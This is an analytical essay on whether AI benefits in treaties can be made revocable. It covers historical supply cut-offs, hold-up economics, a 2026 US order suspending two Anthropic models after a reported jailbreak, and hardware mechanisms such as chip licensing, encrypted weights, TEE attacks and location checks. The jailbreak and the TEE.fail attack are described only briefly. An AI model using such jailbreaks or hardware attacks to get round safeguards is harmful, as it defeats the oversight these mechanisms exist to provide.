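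The dispute concerned the S-400, a Russian air defence system that Turkey had ordered. American officials feared that if Turkey operated both the S-400 and the F-35, Russia could use the S-400 to learn about the F-35's capabilities. In June 2019 the Pentagon gave Turkey until the end of July to abandon the purchase. The first Russian equipment arrived in mid-July, and within days the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme.

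The United States withdrew Turkey's place in the F-35 programme and its supply of future aircraft. The Pentagon said at the time that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in projected work over the life of the programme. It also expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving production elsewhere. Newdick reports that the Pentagon had largely phased out the Turkish contracts only by 2022, so Turkish factories kept supplying parts for about three years after the announcement, for an aircraft that Turkey could not buy.

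The warning was clear, set a deadline and concerned a benefit that Turkey valued. It failed possibly because Erdoğan did not believe it. The United States needed Turkish parts, and expelling a NATO ally would be awkward. Two weeks before the first delivery, President Donald Trump said publicly that the previous administration had treated Turkey unfairly over the purchase of American air defences. After their meeting, Erdoğan said Trump himself had told him there would be no sanctions. These statements may have made the Pentagon's deadline seem less firm.

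Alternatively, Erdoğan may have believed the warning and bought the S-400 anyway. By then Turkey had a contract with Russia, and giving in to a public American deadline would have been embarrassing. The air force and the manufacturers, not the president who made the decision, would bear most of the loss. Both explanations may be partly right, and we cannot distinguish between them from the outcome alone.

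Turkey has looked for substitutes since its removal from the F-35 program. Seven years later, it has maintained its air force but has nothing equivalent to the F-35. In 2024, the United States approved a possible sale of 40 new F-16s and upgrade kits for 79 older ones, but progress has been slow. Turkey has also signed an agreement for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing drones and its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which still has problems with its engine supply.

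At the Pentagon on 30 November 2026, Turkish Defence Minister Yaşar Güler asked to rejoin the F-35 programme and buy all 100 aircraft on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. The next day Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and that the United States would supply the F-35s.

Trump's announcement has not yet settled the matter. The State Department said afterwards that its position had not changed. A law from the 2020 budget year forbids the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the Russian system. Once Turkey no longer has it, the law still requires a certification to Congress and a waiting period. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants proof that the missiles have gone before any sale. Turkey has been discussing transferring the system to the United Arab Emirates since July, according to a *Wall Street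 Journal* report quoted in Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026). But as of early December nobody had announced a final agreement, a recipient or a date, and Congress could still block the sale.

If Turkey does hand over the missiles, the exclusion will have achieved something, though seven years late. That result would be harder to repeat with AI. An S-400 battery is a large object, so inspectors can confirm that it has left the country, but a government that gave up a secretly trained model could keep a copy on a few disks.

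Turkey would also have to give up the missiles first and then rely on Congress to allow the aircraft sale. If it gave them up and still received no aircraft, other states would have less reason to undo a violation in the hope of regaining a benefit.

### What three failures can show

In all three cases, withdrawal took much longer than closing an API account would, and the threat of withdrawal did not prevent the conduct the supplier objected to.

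| Case | What the supplier had said beforehand | From first step to full withdrawal | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | Suspended one delivery as a warning, without saying what China should change | 14 months | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Canada and India | A test would lead Canada to reassess cooperation | Two years | India kept its weapons, and Canada resumed trade |
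| United States and Turkey | Turkey must drop the S-400 by the end of July 2019 | About three years for the production contracts | Turkey is negotiating to give up the S-400 |

The cases in the table seem to support revocable benefits. Of the three countries, Turkey had received the least that it could use on its own, and only Turkey may undo what it did. China and India already had the essential equipment and knowledge when their suppliers withdrew. This fits the model's prediction that a penalty depends on the gap between the lost benefit and the best substitute. But the cases differ in many other ways. Turkey depends on the United States for much of its defence, and a replaceable missile system is easier to give up than a nuclear weapon. Three cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

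Past withdrawals cannot show how often threats to withdraw work. A supplier normally carries out a threat only after it has failed, so the cases that end in withdrawal are mostly failures. If suppliers made 100 threats and recipients gave in to 80 of them, the other 20 would end in withdrawal, and a historian who studied only those 20 would wrongly conclude that threats never work.

In South Korea, the threat of withdrawal probably worked. In the 1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States and Canada, which were both selling it power reactors, pressed it to cancel and made clear that nuclear cooperation was at risk. South Korea dropped the plant in early 1976. American protection against North Korea was also at stake, so the reactors may not have been decisive. Because Canada never had to withdraw, the episode is much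 less well known than the one with India. When a government gives up such a plan before anyone threatens it, historians have even less evidence to find.

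## Why accept a benefit that can be switched off?

South Korea probably gave up its plutonium plant because it depended on American and Canadian suppliers, which is how treaty designers would want revocable benefits to work. A government deciding whether to join may find the same episode worrying, because that dependence gave foreign suppliers a say over national policy. Pakistan did worse, losing Canadian help later the same year even though it had not tested a nuclear device. A state offered a revocable service therefore has to consider how the supplier might misuse the power to withdraw it.

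### How dependence gives a supplier power

The main danger is hold-up, in which the supplier exploits the recipient's dependence to demand better terms. The earlier model of a cut-off can also show how this danger grows.

Suppose a health ministry can choose between a hosted foreign model, worth 10 a year net of the agreed price, and an open-weight model worth 6 a year. Either model requires spending 20 up front to connect it to hospital records and retrain staff, and changing models later would cost another 20. With the same discount factor as before, a permanent gain of 1 a year is worth 10 in total.

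Before the ministry has built anything, the supplier can demand at most an extra 4 a year, because the ministry would choose the open model if asked for more. Once the ministry has connected its hospitals, leaving costs 20, equivalent to 2 a year forever, so the supplier can demand up to an extra 6 a year. The supplier might ask for money, but a government that controlled it might prefer a vote at the United Nations or a change in the recipient's privacy law.

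If the supplier keeps to the agreed terms, the hosted model is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to the ministry. If the supplier demands as much as it can from the start, the ministry is left with 20. The open model is worth 60 − 20 = 40. A ministry that expects hold-up will therefore refuse the better service, and the supplier loses a customer it could have served profitably on fair terms.

A cut-off can also leave the ministry worse off than if it had never accepted the service. The ministry gains 4 a year over the open model while access lasts, but has to pay 20 to move when access ends. If the supplier withdraws within three years, the ministry would have done better to choose the open model. After four years it comes out slightly ahead.

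The table shows the highest risks at which the ministry would still choose the hosted model, taking each risk separately.

| Yearly value of the open model | Most the supplier can demand | Acceptable chance of hold-up | Acceptable chance of a cut-off each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 a year | 67% | 22% |
| 9 | 3 a year | 33% | 6% |

A better open model limits what the supplier can demand, but it also makes the ministry less willing to take a risk, because the hosted service offers only a small advantage over it. As open models improve, suppliers will have to be more trustworthy to keep their customers.

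Dennis and colleagues warn that a benefit can start out favourable and become coercive once public services depend on it, because the supplier can then threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopts certain policies. They add that a leading AI state could coerce others even before they depend on it, by restricting a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade and then offering to ease the restriction as a treaty benefit. Poorer countries might accept such a deal even though it harmed them in the long run.

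### Control over a network

Countries can become dependent without anyone planning it. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that international networks tend to develop a few hubs that almost everyone uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information passing through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and stop others from using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

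One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. Banks set it up in the 1970s because it was more convenient than telex. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, which the United States had pushed for. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 under American pressure, although European governments opposed the new American sanctions.

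Hosted AI also has hubs, since a few American companies run the best closed models, and both effects apply to it. The supplier can close an account and can often see what the customer asks. For Fable 5, one of its strongest models, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. A ministry using such a model to look for flaws in its own software would reveal them to a foreign company.

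Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and institutions to exploit a hub. The United States had built these up for finance over many years, but existing export law turned out to be enough for hosted AI.

### Why revocable benefits need more trust

A recipient of API access has to trust the supplier for as long as it uses the service, whereas a recipient of a lump sum no longer has to once the money has arrived. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore notes that revocable benefits "require more credibility" from the state that offers them.

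It suggests several ways for the United States to gain that credibility. Congress could ratify the commitment as a formal treaty, and the parties could agree in advance what the United States would lose by breaking it. The United States could also build a record by making and keeping smaller promises about AI, though breaking other promises, such as by withdrawing security guarantees to NATO allies, would damage that record.

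Another suggestion is to proceed in small steps that both sides can reverse. China, for example, might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This seems fair, and it would protect China from hold-up. But a state that receives only revocable benefits may then offer only revocable restraint, and a treaty that either side can abandon in a week gives neither much security.

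These methods may all fail if one country gets far enough ahead in AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI could let the leading state break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other states that fear this might refuse a deal they would otherwise want, even if they are wrong about what the leader could do.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two closely related models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

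On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", in a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, this was probably the first export control on particular AI models.

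The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

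Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. It describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a general way round them. Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

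Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the letter contained no evidence that outsiders could use to judge the government's case. The two sides were already in court because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Who was right mattered little to users abroad, because they had not caused the flaw and could not fix it.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries among those who lost access. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, but lost that access within days. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News.

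The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all American, use Mythos 5 but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the order, and both models were available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose any malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The last promise goes well beyond fixing one jailbreak and is arguably a case of hold-up, with the company as the dependent party. The government may also have thought that one fix would not be enough for models this capable.

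### What the order can and cannot tell a treaty designer

The order took effect within hours, whereas the Soviet, Canadian and American withdrawals described earlier took between 14 months and about three years. It was also much less precise than a treaty penalty should be, because it was aimed at foreigners but deprived American customers of the models too.

Part of the problem was that the government defined its target by nationality. A company cannot easily tell whether a user in Chicago has a Canadian passport, but it can close the account of a foreign ministry of health or block connections from one country. A treaty penalty against a single state could therefore be more precise, although people in that state would find ways round it, as Italian programmers did in 2023.

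The direct loss was probably small for most people. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone had built critical systems around it, and older Claude models still worked. In the model above, if a service is worth 4 a year more than its substitute, a user who goes without it for 19 days loses about 0.2. Withdrawing an AI model after three years of daily use would do far more damage.

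The order did not punish anyone for breaking a treaty, and the United States had not asked foreign governments to do anything in return for access. Those governments could not have avoided losing access by behaving differently, so the episode gives no evidence about whether the threat of a cut-off would deter a secret training run.

The order may still affect whether future threats to cut off access work, because a state that could lose access even while complying has less reason to comply. One order does not bring that risk anywhere near 62.5%, the limit in the earlier trust game, but it gives governments a reason to think the risk is above zero.

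The episode also weakens the earlier argument that lost revenue discourages a supplier from closing accounts unfairly. In June the Commerce Department made the decision, but Anthropic lost the business and had to apologise to its customers. A government has less reason to avoid a cut-off when a company bears the losses.

Companies can promise to resist an order to suspend access. RUSI notes that Microsoft had publicly committed to going to court if a government ordered such a suspension in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but a hospital could not wait for a judgment, and Anthropic complied the same day.

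### What allies asked for at the G7

Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that these partners could be countries or companies. The representatives argued that allies with better models could better defend themselves against rivals such as China. A White House official replied only that the administration was in communication with its allies and was still dealing with its security concerns.

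At a lunch on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron made the same case to President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies. He welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. According to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), he also warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models can be switched off like a lamp. Macron was appealing to the supplier's self-interest, because customers who fear a sudden cut-off will pay less or go elsewhere.

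Silicon Canals reports that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, said democracies needed unhindered access to the best models to protect their critical infrastructure. Losing that access is a harder problem than a programmer losing an assistant, because if a power grid operator loses its model while attackers have a strong one, the harm to the operator depends on what the attackers can do with theirs.

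In a joint statement at their summit, G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*). At a lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the meeting led to no binding agreement (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

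The Commerce Department lifted the order two weeks later but kept the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU resumed talks with Anthropic about Mythos and meanwhile had access to an OpenAI cybersecurity model. An Emirati official told Axios that partners should help set the controls rather than just have them imposed.

By September the United States had a "trusted partner" programme, but it was a way for companies to get the most advanced models before their public release, not the guarantee that allied governments had asked for in Évian. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how the programme worked.

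In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The declaration sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, which mentions no promise of access to models. An American official told the *Financial Times* that Japan, India and Britain were among the signatories. Five months after the order, no known agreement guaranteed allies the use of the technology they had agreed to help protect.

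### Plans that came before the order

States can protect themselves by developing their own models, buying from several suppliers or keeping an open-weight model ready. Supporters often call this AI sovereignty, though few countries could make every part of an AI system themselves.

The June order strengthened the case for such plans, but several of the best known were older.

| Plan | When it became public | Connection with the order of 12 June |
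|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT, a Latin American model | February 2026 | Earlier |
| The EU's technology sovereignty package | Early June 2026 | Earlier |
| Canada's plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies | Early June 2026 | Earlier |
| A "fully sovereign" British model, backed by BAE Systems and others | June 2026 | Announced at about the same time, but probably in preparation for longer |
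| More French money for the country's AI industry | 17 June 2026 | Macron presented it as insurance if cooperation failed |

The EU package includes support for European open-source AI tools and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand the EU's computing infrastructure. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) calls the American order another boost for this agenda. That is reasonable, but the order cannot have caused the package, which the European Commission had already announced. In February, the American think tank CFR had already written about countries that wanted assured access to AI without the risks of foreign dependence.

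Only the French pledge in the table clearly came after the order, and the report of it gives no amount. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), but his government had announced its plan before the order. Showing that one cut-off led many governments to spend more would require budgets that list what they added after 12 June.

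### Hedges that keep a penalty and hedges that remove it

All these plans would reduce the harm from a future cut-off, even one imposed for a real violation. But some would weaken that penalty much more than others.

The health ministry in the earlier example has an open model worth 6 a year and a switching cost of 20. If it broke the treaty and lost access two years later, it would lose 32.4 from using the worse model and 16.2 from switching, or 48.6 in total. If its government developed a national model worth 9 a year, the loss would halve to 24.3.

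The ministry could instead spend an extra 5 at the start to make its hospital system work with several models, so that switching later would cost 5 instead of 20. The penalty for a violation would fall to about 36.5. The ministry would also lose much less from an arbitrary withdrawal, so even after paying the extra 5, it would accept a yearly cut-off risk of up to 39%, compared with 22% before.

A treaty should encourage members to make their systems easy to move, perhaps by requiring suppliers to use common technical standards. This would protect hospitals from sudden disruption while keeping most of the penalty of expulsion. However, a member whose national model nearly matches the best hosted one has much less reason to fear expulsion.

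Building a national model may also conflict with the treaty. If members have promised not to train models above a threshold, a state cannot build a substitute as good as a hosted model that exceeds it. Inspectors might find it hard to tell a government preparing for an unfair cut-off from one preparing to cheat, because both would buy chips, hire engineers and train models close to the limit.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection, since other developers have already paid for the training. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push more countries towards open ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that downloads Qwen can keep running it without China's help, but it relies on Chinese companies to publish new versions and still needs chips, most of which use American technology.

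A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments intended to work with the American system where possible and "build around what we can't". This is a sensible policy for a recipient. But if a treaty relies on hosted access, each arbitrary cut-off gives recipients more reason to build alternatives, so the next legitimate cut-off has less force.

### China's suspicion of the H20

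Recipients can worry about a hidden switch even in goods they have bought. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the American export limits of the time. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that the American government would let it resume H20 sales, which had stopped in April.

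The regulator asked Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the chip and to hand over documents. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for controlling them remotely. Its chief security officer argued in a public post that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

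China published no technical evidence for its suspicion. In August, according to news reports, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. The authorities may have been worried about security, but they also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and were negotiating with the United States over trade. Any of these could explain the summons.

Whatever the motive, the dispute shows how hard it is for a supplier to prove that a switch does not exist. A buyer can test a chip for years without finding a deliberately hidden function. Public proposals for tracking were enough to cast doubt on a product that, according to its maker, had no tracking function. A treaty that used chip locks would at least have to declare them, because a recipient that discovered a secret one would probably distrust every other chip from the same supplier.

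### Dependence with an assured supply

Many states already depend on foreign suppliers for essential goods. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear reactors but does not enrich its own uranium. It can accept this dependence partly because several countries sell enriched uranium and power companies can store enough to run a reactor for a long time. A state can also have several AI suppliers, but it cannot stockpile API access.

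The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose usual supply fails. The agency's governing board approved this fuel bank in 2010, and the last of the uranium arrived in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, about enough for the full core of one large reactor. Donors gave about $150 million for it, including $50 million from the American investor Warren Buffett through a non-profit organisation.

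To use the bank, a country must have lost the fuel supply for a nuclear power plant and be unable to replace it on the market or through another government. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, with no finding that it diverted nuclear material and no open case about its compliance. The country pays the market price in advance. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium, which mattered to developing countries that suspected the scheme was meant to keep the technology from them.

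These rules protect a state against a cut-off only if it has kept its promises. An AI treaty with a similar reserve could make members safer without weakening the penalty for cheating. If the ministry faced a 20% risk of unfair withdrawal each year, and a reserve fully covered four out of five such withdrawals, the remaining risk would be 4% a year. That is low enough for the ministry to choose the hosted model even if the open one was worth 9.

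But the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a weak precedent in some ways. No country is publicly known to have drawn on it, so nobody knows whether it would deliver quickly in a political crisis. It also covers only part of the supply chain, because a factory still has to turn the uranium into fuel rods. And because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

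A state may also conclude from its own history that no assurance is good enough. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to help build Eurodif, a French-based enrichment plant, and was entitled to a tenth of its output. After the 1979 revolution Iran's new government stopped its payments, and the two sides spent years arguing over the money and the uranium. Iran eventually got its money back but never received any enriched uranium. It has often cited the dispute as a reason to enrich its own, although it had abandoned part of the agreement.

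A reserve for AI would also be harder to run than one for uranium. Enriched uranium keeps for decades, but a stored model can become outdated within a year, so the supplier would have to deliver each new version to the reserve while relations were still good. The reserve would need enough chips to serve every hospital and ministry that might suddenly lose access, and they would have to be in a country where the supplier's government could not simply order them switched off. If the reserve were in the United States, a letter like the one Anthropic received could shut down both the reserve and the service it was meant to replace on the same afternoon.

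## Can a transferred chip or model be made revocable?

A state that keeps its chips and weights at home doesn't have to worry that a foreign reserve will be switched off, but its supplier then has little left to withdraw. Engineers have proposed ways for a supplier to stop a chip or model from working after delivery. A chip can require a licence that expires. A supplier can encrypt a model's weights so that only certain protected machines can run them. Two parties can also divide a model so that neither can run it alone. Location checks do less, because they only show where a delivered chip is.

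Some ordinary machines can already be locked remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that the dealer had locked it. No supplier is known to have a similar lock on exported AI chips.

| Method | In commercial use | Demonstrated or simulated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
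| Licensed chips | Paid unlocking of features on some Intel processors | Slowing a simulated AI chip | Expiring licences for exported AI chips |
| Encrypted weights | Protected hardware in data centres | No complete treaty device is publicly known | Devices that can resist a government |
| Split models | Dividing a model among one owner's chips | Dividing a model among strangers' computers | A model divided between states |
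| Location checks | Software that lets owners monitor their chips | Timed signals to Nvidia's H100 | A legal requirement for exported chips |

### A licence that runs out

The licensing idea comes from two American reports published in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation called it offline licensing, and the think tank CNAS (2024) proposed similar "operating licenses", which the chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version in detail.

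1. The regulator creates a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, so the regulator could send the file by email.
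4. The chip checks the signature, records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another licence.

The regulator can cut a recipient off by no longer issuing it licences. This works even if the recipient has moved the chips to a shielded room that no "off" signal could reach, because the computing allowed by its existing licences eventually runs out, as reactor fuel does.

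Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needed 58 days to match GPT-4's training, so a recipient that had saved nine of these licences for each chip could finish a run of that size after being cut off. Petrie suggests regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

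Existing chips might not be able to handle weekly licences. Petrie's design could record used licences in a small permanent memory, which may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits would need licences that last about 18 days each to work for five years.

A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the RAND version would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for reduced performance after a licence expires.

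Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested finer control on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Reducing one part of the chip's fast memory to an eighth of its normal size made it up to 80% slower at reading a user's request, but hardly affected how fast it wrote the answer. Delaying access to the same memory slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. A supplier could use such controls to impose the small, repeated penalties that Schelling recommended for foreign aid. But Ma and Forzani designed the controls to restrain a misbehaving AI system and tested them on models answering requests, so the results do not show how much the controls would slow a secret training run.

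Nvidia has tried slowing chips. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one card, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way round it on most of the others. Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler because the chip would not have to recognise what kind of work it was doing, but it would have to withstand governments, which are much stronger opponents than gamers and miners.

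In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that off-switches for AI chips still needed research, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for chips with them to become widespread. A treaty signed now would therefore have to deal with many chips that have neither licensing nor an off-switch, and a recipient could refuse a firmware update that added licensing.

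### Weights that only certain machines can read

A licence controls all the work a chip does. A supplier that cares mainly about one model can instead give the recipient an encrypted copy of the model's weights and provide the decryption key only to machines that pass a test.

The test relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. When the machine starts, it checks that its software is genuine. It then sends the supplier a report of its state, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the report shows the expected hardware and software, the supplier sends the decryption key to the protected area. The recipient can then query the model without seeing the weights. To make access revocable, the supplier can have the machine erase the decryption key after, say, a week and request it again.

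Nvidia's H100 already has such an environment, which cloud companies use to reassure customers that their data is private. But a large model needs many chips, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that the protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips. Nvidia has since advertised protected links between its newer Blackwell chips.

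The existing protection is meant to stop software attacks and curious cloud employees. Ansari notes that its makers generally don't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a treaty member would have the machine in its own building. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 placed between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove their configuration, and could also use them to undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips. A state could use the same attack to convince a supplier that an ordinary computer was a protected one, and receive the decryption key.

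Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would enclose an AI chip together with a second processor that controls everything going in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Weights would leave the enclosure only when encrypted, and only approved devices could decrypt them. The design would be public so both the supplier and the recipient could check it for hidden functions.

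The second processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on training compute or a requirement to hold a current licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working, though this interval could change. Three months would be long enough to finish a large training run, as would the 90-day notice period in the American rule on remote access.

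In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are confident that some version of a revocation mechanism is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The same device could also make access permanent. Petrie and colleagues describe a leading state placing its model on another state's devices and giving that state "irrevocable private black box access". The recipient could use the model without fear of a cut-off, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. To be able to penalize the recipient, the supplier therefore needs the power to withhold the key later, as well as encrypting the weights. A cautious recipient will object to that power.

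Even a perfect lock would add little to the penalty if models go out of date quickly. In the earlier calculation, it would raise the loss from a cut-off only slightly, from 30.5 to 32.4, if an old copy loses 20% of its value each year. If the copy loses only 5% a year, even a lock with a 50% chance of holding would raise the expected loss from 22.1 to about 27. Locks on weights are therefore most useful under a treaty that succeeds in slowing AI down, because old copies then keep their value longer.

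### Dividing a model between two owners

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing numbers to the next. The recipient could run the first half of the layers and send the results to the supplier, which would run the rest and return the answer. If the supplier stopped running its half, the recipient's half would be of little use on its own.

Companies routinely divide large models among chips in the same data centre. In 2022, a research system called Petals did this over the internet, running a model with 176 billion parameters on computers belonging to different people. The model produced about one word or part of a word per second.

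The recipient could try to rebuild the missing half. While the service was running, it could use what it sent to the supplier and what came back to train new layers that give the same results. This is a form of distillation, and it is easier the fewer layers the supplier keeps. The supplier may also be able to reconstruct the recipient's questions from the numbers it receives.

Secret sharing is a more secure way to divide a model. Suppose one of its weights is 7. The supplier can pick and keep a random number, say 5,832, and give the recipient −5,825, so that the two add up to 7. Neither number on its own reveals the weight. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own number by 3, getting 17,496 and −17,475, which add up to 21.

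Multiplying a secret weight by a known number is the easy case. In a real system the questions are usually secret too, and the parties cannot do some of the model's steps separately, so they have to exchange many messages. PUMA, a research system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one word or part of a word with a model of only 7 billion parameters. Later systems are faster, but a hospital could hardly use a large model this way.

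A split model has little advantage over an API for a supplier that wants to be able to withdraw access. The supplier still has to run part of the model for every request, and the recipient can still lose access overnight. Splitting makes more sense for a model that two states have developed together and want to use only with each other's consent.

States could also share control over training by using chips that start a large training run only after several governments have signed their approval. Ansari found no prototype of this and rated it speculative.

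### Checking where a chip is

A location check works by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Light is slower in optical fibre, which reduces the likely maximum to about 1,000 kilometres. A late answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be slow. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

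A demonstration with H100 chips used ordinary rented Google servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by an American think tank, estimated that location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually, which is still small compared with the value of the chips.

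Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that smugglers could route the signals through other computers. But a detour delays the reply, so it cannot make a distant chip seem closer. Stealing the chip's key is a more serious threat, because the thief can put it in a computer near the server, which then answers for a chip in another country. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* instead proposes identifying chips by small physical differences, a method that recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests.

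CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, concludes that timed signals would help American officials find smuggled chips at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also identifies serious shortcomings that it says others have neglected, and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

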